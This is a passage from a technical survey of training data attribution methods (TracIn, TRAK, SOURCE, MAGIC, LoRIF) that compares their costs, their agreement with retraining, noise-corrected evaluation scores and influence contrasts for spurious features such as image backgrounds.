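In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive TracIn, a method that does not use an inverse Hessian, from an imaginary training run with one example per step. They credit each step's reduction in the loss on a test input to the example used at that step. Over the whole run, the credits add up exactly to the total reduction in the test loss.

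For a small step, the credit is approximately the step size times the dot product of the test input's gradient and the training example's gradient. Storing the parameters at every step would be impractical, so the usable version takes k saved checkpoints and computes

Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∇q(θᵢ)ᵀ · ∇ℓₖ(θᵢ),

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i, ηᵢ is the step size around that time, and q is the test loss. This takes one gradient per checkpoint for each training example and each query. A positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss, which matches the sign convention for removal.

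TracIn measures how much an example contributed to learning in one training run, not the effect of removing it. If two training images are identical, TracIn counts both as contributing, even if removing just one would change almost nothing. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but it causes errors when TracIn is used to estimate the effect of deleting a single image.

Influence estimates also depend on which checkpoints are used. Late in training, the losses are nearly flat and the gradients are small, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run can be more informative than the last one. In an image classifier trained with some wrong labels, Pruthi and colleagues found that an early checkpoint highlighted mislabeled deer and frogs, while a later one highlighted trucks.

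Yang, Yue and colleagues defend an even simpler score, the dot product of the two gradients at only the final parameters. They argue that scores from different checkpoints can cancel each other out, and that errors in approximating the inverse Hessian of a deep network may do more harm than leaving it out. To make the score more stable without extra training, they average it over versions of the network in which dropout switches off randomly chosen units. They concede that the score can fail when the network is undertrained.

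They claim only that the dot product reliably indicates whether an example helps or harms. Koh and Liang showed with images of the digit 7 that even this does not always hold. Grosse and colleagues found that the dot product matched the proximal Bregman response function less well than EK-FAC or LiSSA did.

### Random projection and averaging: TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduce a deep network to a regression problem with a manageable number of features. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, set out the algorithm step by step:

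1. Near the trained parameters, treat the network's output as a linear function of them. The gradient of the output on an example then plays the part of that example's features in a regression.
2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it from one number per parameter to k numbers. Random projection approximately preserves dot products if k is large enough.
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula for regression to the shortened gradients.
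4. Repeat these steps for several independently trained networks and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the others, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for any one query.

Let φₖ be the shortened gradient of training example k and φ_q that of the query, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the shortened gradients of all training examples. The simplified score from one network is

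ℓ′ₖ · φ_qᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φₖ,

where ℓ′ₖ is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the network's output. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has only k rows and is a simplified Gauss-Newton matrix for the shortened gradients. The full formula also includes the curvature of the loss and divides by one minus the leverage, but Park and colleagues found that leaving these out made little practical difference. (They subtract the output without the example from the output with it, so the signs of their published scores are the reverse of those used here.)

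Averaging over networks brings TRAK closer to the average effect of removing an example across random seeds, which is what matters for a model that will be retrained. It also multiplies the computation, because each network needs its own training run and gradients. Tong and colleagues find that TRAK's random projection and linear approximation can both distort the ranking of examples substantially, although examples with large effects can still be distinguished from those with small ones.

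Deng and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* that dropout can provide some of the benefit of averaging with less computation. On a small digit classifier, one trained network with 25 random dropout patterns predicted the outputs of retrained models slightly better than five separately trained networks did without dropout. Each pass also used a new random projection, and using 25 projections without dropout gave about half of the improvement over a single pass.

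### Differentiation through the training run

Another approach, called unrolled differentiation, follows the effect of an example through each training step, so it does not need to assume that training converged. Take gradient descent with step size η on the summed loss J, and let δₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t shift as weight comes off example k. Differentiating one training step gives

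δₜ₊₁ = (I − η·Hₜ)·δₜ + η·∇ℓₖ(θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of J at that step. The last term is the effect of weakening the example's pull in the current step. The other term carries earlier shifts forward, and later training shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upward. TracIn leaves out this carrying forward and compares the two gradients at the moment when the network uses the example.

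If the curvature c and the example's gradient stayed constant, the shift after T steps would be the gradient times

(1 − (1 − ηc)ᵀ) / c,

where the raised T is an exponent. With a suitable step size and positive curvature, this approaches 1/c as training continues, which gives the ordinary influence formula. In a flat direction it approaches ηT, which is finite. Training for a limited time thus keeps the shift bounded without any damping.

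SOURCE, introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. It then passes a training example's effect from one segment to the next. The method needs several checkpoints and a separate EK-FAC estimate of the curvature for each segment. It suits networks whose training stopped early or had more than one stage, such as general training followed by fine-tuning. In the multi-stage case, a formula that uses only the final model doesn't account for the change of data between stages.

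MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the derivative without this simplification. It works backward from the query, because following δₜ forward would require a separate vector for every training example. With gradient descent, it starts with u = ∇q at the final parameters and goes through the training steps in reverse. At each step it adds η·uᵀ·∇ℓₖ(θₜ) to the score of each example k in that step's batch, then replaces u with (I − η·Hₜ)·u. One backward pass therefore gives the scores of all training examples for one query.

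The backward pass needs the parameters at every step, but storing them all would take too much space, so MAGIC saves some and recomputes the rest. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, report that the original scheme needs disk space proportional to log N for N training steps and computation proportional to N·log N. They add a scheme that reduces computation to be proportional to N but needs disk space proportional to √N. For 10,000 steps, log N is about 13 (in base 2) and √N is 100.

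MAGIC gives the exact derivative for one run with a fixed seed and order of examples, but using it to predict the effect of removing examples completely is still a linear approximation. The derivative can also become extremely large, because each backward step makes u larger in directions with negative curvature. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters for 30,518 steps and found that u grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of u removed the overflow, but the scores still did not predict the results of retraining. Scores for short stretches, often of 100 steps, did predict them within the same run, but had almost no correlation with the scores from a run with a different seed.

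### Costs compared

| Method | Curvature | Networks to train | Main storage | Cost of a new query | What the score refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients, LiSSA | Hessian or Gauss-Newton, usually damped | 1 | Final parameters | High: a new iterative solution | A small change to one trained network |
| EK-FAC | Approximate Gauss-Newton, damped | 1 | Eigenvectors and curvatures for each layer | Low for the inverse, but needs the training gradients | A small change to one trained network |
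| TracIn | None | 1 | Several checkpoints | Needs the training gradients at each checkpoint | Contribution to learning in one run |
| TRAK | Gauss-Newton on projected gradients | Several | Projected gradients for each network | Low | Average over seeds |
| SOURCE | Approximate Gauss-Newton for each segment | 1 | Several checkpoints and their curvature estimates | Moderate: repeats the work for each segment | One run, approximately |
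| MAGIC | Exact, at every step | 1 | Intermediate states of the run | High: another backward pass through training | One run, exactly to first order |

Any of these methods can average influence estimates over several training runs, though the computation grows with the number of runs. Only TRAK does this as a standard step.

### Current tools and scale

On a dataset the size of Waterbirds, storage is a minor problem for methods that use projection. The full gradients of 4,795 images for a network with 25 million parameters would take about 480 gigabytes, but projecting them to 4,096 numbers each reduces this to 79 megabytes. With millions of examples and longer projected gradients, reading the stored values takes most of the time in a query. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this loading time in *LoRIF* for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores projected gradients. With 233,000 training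 examples and 1,000 queries, loading the gradients took 96% of the total 211 seconds.

LoRIF makes the stored gradients even smaller. In each layer, a projected gradient is a matrix with d₁ columns and d₂ rows. LoRIF approximates this matrix as the product of one column and one row. If d₁ is 192 and d₂ is 768, it stores 960 numbers instead of 147,456. This cut the time in the same test to 11 seconds.

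The curvature matrix for such a layer would have 147,456 rows and take up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients vary most and assumes the others have no curvature apart from the damping. This reduced the time to 7 seconds. Both steps introduce errors, but they make longer projections practical, and Li and colleagues found that longer projections improved the scores more than storing each gradient more precisely did. They applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

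Several open-source libraries implement these methods. According to Quirke and colleagues, dattri covers a wide range of them, with benchmarks on models up to the size of GPT-2 small, and Kronfluence provides K-FAC and EK-FAC for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their own library, Bergson, includes the first public implementations of MAGIC and SOURCE. It can store gradients on disk for repeated queries, or compute scores as it reads the training data and discard the gradients. For fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added weights, it can compute gradients for those weights alone, which makes each gradient much smaller.

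Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full differentiation through training that the budget allows. The choice also depends on which files are available, because MAGIC and SOURCE need access to the training run or its checkpoints, and the developers of many open models publish only the final parameters. An investigator can use MAGIC or SOURCE to study her own fine-tuning of such a model, but not the training that came before it.

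## How well the estimates predict retraining

The direct test of an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure the actual change in the query. Retraining is slow, so researchers usually do this for a few dozen or a few hundred examples and report the correlation between the estimated and actual changes. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither measures whether the estimates are the right size. In the model with three training examples, the Spearman correlation is 1 even though the scores for A and C are too small by a factor of 3.3.

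### Early tests on small models

Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a handwritten digit that their logistic regression misclassified. For the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value, the estimated changes in the loss on this digit closely matched the actual changes after retraining. This match is expected from the derivation, since the model's loss is convex and has a single minimum.

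Influence functions can fail even for a linear model if its loss has a kink. A support vector machine's loss is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary and rises linearly for the rest. The second derivative is zero on both parts, however close an example is to the kink. Koh and Liang found that the scores greatly overestimated the real effects of retraining. When they kept the same trained weights but computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the Pearson correlation between the scores and the real effects was 0.95.

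They tested the estimates on a neural network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digit images. For the 100 training images with the most influence on one test digit, the Pearson correlation between estimated and real changes was 0.86, even though training had not converged. To measure the real changes, they removed an image and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, 6% of the original 500,000, instead of retraining from scratch. This shows how an existing network would adjust, but a network trained from scratch without the image could differ in other ways.

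### Deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on a range of networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. A network with one hidden layer reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with an iterative approximation made little difference, so the approximation did not cause most of the error.

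For larger networks, they took the 40 training images with the most influence on a test image and continued training without each one in turn, again for 6% of the original steps. The table lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep and gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
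|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On the digits, the estimates get worse as the networks get deeper, and weight decay improves all of them. The pattern is less regular on CIFAR-10, where the estimates for three of the five networks are better without weight decay.

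The correlation also depends on the choice of test and training images. In the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It fell considerably when Basu and colleagues took training images from the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the top. The ranking is therefore most reliable at the top, and the order of the examples further down isn't trustworthy.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15 for two test images. Basu and colleagues also trained the same network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of this size can hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so the low correlations may be due to noise in retraining as much as to errors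 in the estimates.

Basu and colleagues continued training from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. They defended this shortcut because they had compared the two methods and found similar correlations. Later work found a much larger difference between the two.

### Five sources of the mismatch

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) started with real retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it produced an influence estimate. After each change, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data had moved.

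| Change to the retraining | Why the result differs | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones | Training may end in a different minimum | Warm-start gap |
| Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | Damping has this effect | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with one that the current outputs already minimise | Further training no longer improves the fit to the other examples | Non-convergence gap |
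| Treat the outputs as linear and the loss as quadratic | The real response is curved | Linearisation error |
| Solve the resulting equations approximately | The solver stops early or adds sampling noise | Solver error |

The warm-start gap arises because a network with more parameters than training examples can fit the data in many ways. In a linear model of this kind trained with squared error, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point. Retraining from the trained parameters therefore ends near them, while retraining from the original random ones can end at a different solution.

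The changes for the starting point, damping and convergence together give the proximal Bregman response function, the local adjustment that a damped Gauss-Newton score estimates. Its objective includes a term, Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ), that holds the outputs near their current values. With squared error or cross-entropy, this term is equivalent to the training loss on a dataset whose labels are the network's current predictions. One can therefore compute the adjustment for a Waterbirds network by giving every training image the network's predicted probabilities as its label, then continuing training while pushing up the loss on the gull image to be removed and penalizing movement of the parameters.

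Bae and colleagues applied this breakdown to logistic regression, fully connected and convolutional networks, an autoencoder and a small language model, removing 20 random training examples from each. All five differences were small for logistic regression. For the networks, most of the mismatch came from the starting point, damping and incomplete convergence. Incomplete convergence contributed the most in the language model, which they trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting. In most networks, linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences.

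They also compared the estimated changes in test loss on the digit images with three kinds of real change. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
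| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, a correlation needs to be above about 0.44 to differ reliably from zero, so none of the correlations for retraining from the original start show any predictive power. The estimates correlate much better with the proximal Bregman response function. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation was 0.93 but the Spearman correlation was only 0.52, probably because the estimates got a few large effects right and put many small ones in the wrong order. The choice of examples may also explain why Basu and colleagues found better agreement after continued training, since they removed the most influential images and Bae and colleagues removed random ones.

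Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining. They argue that the scores are therefore good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. They also regard the non-convergence gap as a nuisance in the retraining test, because it comes from training for longer rather than from removing the example.

This defense helps less when someone wants to delete data and train a new model. The new model starts from random parameters, so the warm-start gap is part of the effect they want to predict. The penalty on changed outputs is also a problem because it discourages large changes in what the network has learned, such as a switch from relying on the background to relying on the bird. Close agreement with the result of this penalized training therefore shows that the scores are accurate as local estimates, but retraining is still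 needed to test whether deleting the images has the predicted effect.

The breakdown also shows which errors better computation can reduce. More damping reduces the solver and linearisation errors but widens the proximity gap. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. This is consistent with the poor results Basu and colleagues found for wide networks, because linearisation was only a small part of the total error. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

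### Fading over the course of training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence scores:

1. The loss is convex, so each weight on the removed example gives one set of trained parameters. An invertible Hessian at the trained parameters is enough.
2. The Hessian has a stable inverse. In their ResNet the most negative curvature was about −5, far larger than the usual weight penalty of about 0.0001. Restricting the calculation to the directions of strongest curvature avoids the instability.
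3. The path of training does not matter. In fact, nothing guarantees that retraining reaches the nearby solution, so an estimate has to follow the training steps.
4. The effects of separate steps simply add up, as TracIn assumes. Differentiating through the whole run avoids this assumption.
5. The final parameters change in proportion to the example's weight.

They found remedies for the first four but not for the fifth. Let S be the sum of all step sizes so far, and let ε be the change in the example's weight. Under their conditions, the distance between the original parameters and those from the changed run is at most

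C·ε·S·(1 + e^(2AS)),

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The exponential allows a tiny initial difference to become large as training goes on. An upper bound alone would not prove that this happens, but Schioppa and colleagues measured exponential growth in BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify movie reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used the same batches and the same random numbers in both runs, so the growth did not come from different seeds.

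One experiment tested influence scores computed at a single checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. Training then continued with slightly less weight on one training example at a time. In BERT, the correlation between the scores and the actual changes in loss was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. In the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

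Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, and that they should not be judged by retraining from scratch. The scores still helped to correct wrong predictions through brief fine-tuning. For each wrong prediction, the researchers changed the labels of the 50 most influential training examples to the test input's correct label, then fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. This worked more often than relabeling random examples from the wrongly predicted class, although the average gain in success rate was only 2% for the ResNet.

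The experiments follow individual runs, so they don't show whether the average over many runs is also unpredictable. Two runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the removed example, and averaging would cancel out those differences.

### Random seeds and the effect of one example

Suppose that removing one image changes a network's reliance on the background by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds. If we train m networks with the image and m without it, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/m) standard deviations. For this error to be half the size of the effect, m must be 80,000. With only one network on each side, the measured difference is almost entirely noise, and even perfect influence scores would barely correlate with it.

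Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore call the leave-one-out test noisy rather than broken. In their view, a training set determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. An influence estimate should predict how that distribution changes, so a poor match with individual retrained models doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. Their experiments showed that common methods can give a good approximation of the distribution after one example is removed.

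Removing an example can also change how much the results vary between retraining runs while barely changing their average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but greatly increased the differences between runs. On digit images, they predicted that removing certain examples would make the results vary less, and retraining confirmed this. An image could therefore affect how much a network's reliance on a spurious feature, such as the background, varies between runs without changing its average reliance.

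They also prove that differentiating through training can yield the ordinary influence formula even when the loss isn't convex. If training settles at a local minimum, the derivative approaches the formula's value plus a component in the flat directions, which the formula leaves undetermined. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component barely affected the predictions. But the proof assumes that step sizes shrink steadily and that the derivative stays bounded. The exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured gives reason to doubt that the derivative stays bounded in larger networks.

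Another way to remove seed noise is to fix the run, as MAGIC does, and compare it with a second run that differs only in the removed example. This works better for explaining an existing model than for planning a new training run, because the scores may not carry over to another seed, as Lee and colleagues found. Fixing the run does not prevent the divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured, because their runs were also fixed this way.

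### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. If the effects in the earlier illustration added up, removing 100 images would change reliance by one standard deviation. Training eight networks with the images and eight without would then give the same relative precision as 80,000 of each did for one image.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, uses this idea. One draws M random subsets of the training set, S₁ to S_M, each containing the same fraction of the data. For each subset S, the influence scores predict the value of the query as

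G(S) = q(θ̂) + the sum of the scores of all examples outside S.

One then trains several networks on S with different seeds and averages their values of the query to get F(S). The LDS for this query is the Spearman correlation

LDS = corr(ranks of G(S₁), …, G(S_M); ranks of F(S₁), …, F(S_M)),

and researchers average it over many queries. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6·Σdⱼ²/(M(M² − 1)), where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset j. For example, if the scores put four subsets in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σdⱼ² is 2 and the LDS is 0.8. Real evaluations need far more subsets.

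A high LDS means that summed scores put random subsets in the right order on average over seeds. Individual scores can still be wrong, because their errors can cancel out in the sum. Random subsets also resemble each other. A random half of the Waterbirds training set usually contains between 21 and 35 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the LDS hardly tests the effect of removing all 56.

Seed noise lowers the LDS even for perfect scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let λ here be the variance of the query between seeds divided by the variance of its average between subsets. With R networks per subset, the noise adds λ/R to the relative variance of the measured values but does not change how they covary with the scores. The Pearson version of the LDS therefore becomes

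measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

For the median query, λ was 3.43 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task (QNLI) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. On CIFAR-10, changing the seed thus had a larger effect on the output than changing the training subset did. At these values of λ, perfect scores would get the following correlations:

| Task | 1 network per subset | 5 networks | 20 networks |
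|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia text, GPT-2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With five networks per subset, a common choice, a measured correlation of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 would be 0.52 without the noise, while the same measurement on QNLI would be 0.41. Comparing raw correlations between tasks, or between evaluations with different numbers of networks, can therefore be misleading. For a single query, correcting for the noise multiplies every method's score by the same factor, so it does not change which method scores highest.

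To correct for the noise, Vary and colleagues estimate the variance between seeds from as few as two networks per subset and subtract its contribution. They tested the correction with TRAK, EK-FAC, SOURCE and TracIn, and it reproduced the usual five-network LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. Randomness in the scores themselves also lowers the LDS, and averaging the scores over several trained networks reduces it. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the benefit of averaging more scores from two sets, with an error below 0.01, although one version of TRAK needed five on CIFAR-10. A reported LDS is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many networks were used to compute the scores and how many were retrained on each subset.

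Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation. With an existing correction for this bias, an LDS computed from 32 subsets was as accurate as one computed from 96 without it. These corrections make the test fairer and reduce the computation it needs, but they don't change the influence scores.

### The choice of question

Two accurate methods can rank the training examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate three choices that define an influence score: the behavior to explain, the change to the data, and the training that follows the change. They tested these choices on a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, because its single minimum let them compute the real effects accurately.

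Changing any of the three choices changed the true ranking. Ranking training examples by their effect on the test loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit, the model's raw output for a class. Removing an example gave a different ranking from giving it extra weight. The effects of taking one gradient step were almost uncorrelated with the effects of moving to the new minimum, which the inverse Hessian estimates. A dot product of gradients and an influence function can therefore give nearly unrelated rankings even in a convex model with no approximation error in either.

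Li and colleagues then compared approximate scores with the exact effects for the same question. The error grew with the size of the step or the change in weight, as one would expect from a linear estimate. They found the same general pattern in a small convolutional network.

The choice of model behavior to trace, called the query, also affects how much retraining improves accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels and used influence scores to find training examples that harmed its predictions on a small trusted set. When they removed the worst 10% according to TracIn and retrained, test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with the logit of the correct class as the query, but by only 1.1 with the loss. For an inverse-Hessian method, the margin between classes gave the largest gain, 2.2 points. No query was best for every method, so an investigator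 should try several that fit the problem and check the results by retraining.

### The training recipe

The accuracy of methods that follow the training run depends on the settings of that run. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but modern networks usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that uses running averages of the gradients and their squares to set a separate step for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the estimate that follows AdamW's updates.

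The estimates were tested under favorable conditions. The experiment left a training example out of a single update, kept the rest of the run the same, and measured the change in the final loss on a validation example. The table compares the Spearman correlations for the two estimates at the highest and lowest learning rates tested. The learning rate scales each training step.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Following AdamW |
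|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the optimizer actually used in training improved the estimates in every case, but lowering the learning rate often improved them more. Larger steps make the linear approximation less accurate at each update, and the errors build up over the rest of the run, so the estimates were better for examples used near the end of training. After accounting for the optimizer, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the linear approximation.

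Bae and colleagues found that linearisation caused little error, but they measured a small adjustment to a finished network. The effect of a change carried through thousands of training updates is much harder to approximate linearly. A very low learning rate makes the effect easier to predict, but it also changes the training run and may produce a worse model, so it makes little sense to lower the rate just to get better scores.

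Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the error for each training example without retraining. The correlation between these estimates and the actual error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use them to decide which scores to distrust, at least for examples from the same run.

### Accuracy to expect today

For a convex model with many more examples than parameters, influence scores should rank the most influential examples in nearly the right order. This includes a classifier trained on the fixed features of a larger network, as long as retraining doesn't change those features.

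For deep networks, influence scores often accurately predict the effect of a small adjustment to the existing network. They can also predict reasonably well how leaving an example out changes a short fine-tuning run, if the learning rate is low and the method follows the actual optimizer. At the higher learning rates common when training small networks from scratch, the best estimate in tests by Deng and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual effect, even with the seed held fixed.

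Someone who plans to delete images and train a new network needs to know the average effect over seeds. Checking the score of one ordinary image usually takes too much compute. For random subsets, the relevant measure is the noise-corrected LDS, which investigators have to compute on their own task because the results depend on the network, the query and the number of models averaged. The ranking is most reliable at the top, but a high rank is still only a reason to test the effect of those examples by removing them together and retraining with several seeds.

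## Measuring influence on a feature instead of a prediction

### What a high score on one input can mean

An influence score usually measures a training example's effect on the loss for one test input, and that loss depends on everything the model uses to classify the input. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds correctly labels a gull over the ocean. A training image may rank among the most influential for this prediction because it has the same label, because its bird has a similar shape and plumage, or because it also shows open water. The score combines these effects into one number.

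In the model with three training examples, an influence score for a prediction can hide how a training example affects each weight. Take a test image with a core value of 1 and a spurious value of 1, such as a less clearly visible gull over the ocean. The model's output for it is w₁ + w₂, so the estimated change in the output is the sum of the changes in the two weights. Because the query is the output instead of the loss, a negative score means the training example raises the output.

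| Removed | Estimated change in core weight w₁ | Estimated change in spurious weight w₂ | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gull over the ocean | +0.031 | +0.035 | +0.066 |
| B, unrecognisable bird on a lake | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| C, gull in a forest | −0.080 | +0.090 | +0.010 |

Removing C moves the two weights in opposite directions, so C's score on this test image is close to zero. An investigator who looked only at this ranking would overlook C, even though removing it more than doubles the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

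### Early results on images and text

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, reported an encouraging result with influence scores for single inputs. They trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using 4,300 images of each. To create a spurious feature, they pasted all the birds onto skies and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. On test images of the backgrounds alone, the network chose the class matching the background 97% of the time. They ranked the training images by their influence on each of 50 inputs with a spurious background. On average, 91% of the top 86 images (1% of the training set) were spurious, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

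This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of all training images counted as spurious. If every training image had one of the planted backgrounds, as in the main experiment, any ranking would have scored 100%. If only images with the same kind of background as the input counted, a random selection would have scored about 50%. But then a method that just found other birds for a bird would have scored 100%, because background and class always went together. Minority examples, such as birds in the bamboo forest, are needed to tell whether a method finds images by background or by class.

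Adebayo and colleagues warned that the method needed much more testing. They had planted the backgrounds, so they knew which inputs to examine and what to look for. Their 2022 study tested the harder case, in which the investigator does not know what the feature is.

Work on text has the same ambiguity. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used influence functions to look for artifacts in language data, such as words that give away the label. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that the most influential training examples often share many words with the test input. Suppose a model labels a pair of sentences from MultiNLI as a contradiction, and the top training pairs all contain "never", as the test pair does. The model may be relying on the negation word. But the scores may also favor texts that share any words with the input, in which case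 the top pairs would share its names and places too. The ranking for one input doesn't show which of its words mattered.

### The influence contrast

Comparing two inputs that differ only in the feature gets around this problem. The influence contrast of a training example is

score on the input with the feature − score on the matched input without it.

For the gull, the matched input would show the same bird in a forest. In the three-example model, the outputs for the two images are w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂. The core weight w₁ cancels when we subtract them, leaving 2w₂. The contrasts are −0.375 for B, +0.069 for A and +0.181 for C, exactly twice the estimated changes in the spurious weight. They make clear that C reduces the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

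The contrast is also an influence score. A score is linear in the query's gradient, so subtracting two scores gives the same result as using the difference between the two outputs as the query. That difference is the model's reliance on the feature for this input. An investigator can therefore average the difference over many matched pairs and compute the scores with a single inverse-Hessian product. Removing an example with a negative contrast in output should lower reliance.

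The cancellation is exact only for outputs. With a squared-error loss, the effect on each image also depends on the model's error there, which is −0.31 for the gull over water and −0.81 for the gull in the forest. A change in the core weight therefore affects the loss more for the forest image. For C, about 29% of the contrast in loss comes from the core weight. The signs also reverse, so a positive contrast in loss marks an example that drives the reliance.

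To use the contrast, an investigator must already know the feature and be able to add it or remove it without changing anything else. This is easy with a text tag on an X-ray. Changing the background was also easy when Waterbirds was built, because the birds had been cut out of their original photos. Changing a person's gender in a portrait is harder. An investigator who has group labels but can't edit the inputs can use the loss on the worst group as the query, though this is only an indirect sign of reliance.

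### Comparing groups of training examples

*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) keeps the test input fixed and compares two groups of training examples. In one of its tasks, the language model BERT classifies sentences as short (15 words on average) or long (25 words on average). Each sentence begins with an extra word, which is "Negative" for 90% of the short sentences and "Positive" for 90% of the long ones. Length is the core feature, and the extra word is the spurious feature.

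For each input, they take all training sentences of the same class and split them into those that begin with the same extra word as the input and those that begin with the other word. They then subtract the second group's average influence from the first's. Class can't explain a difference between the groups, because both have the input's class. Over 40 inputs, the average difference was 0.093 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.019 in a model trained on the same sentences without the extra words, so most of the difference came from the spurious feature.

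Han and Tsvetkov then trained the model to minimise the square of the difference for a while after every 50 ordinary training steps. Each of these rounds brought the difference close to zero, but it partly returned during the ordinary steps that followed. The difference ended at 0.035.

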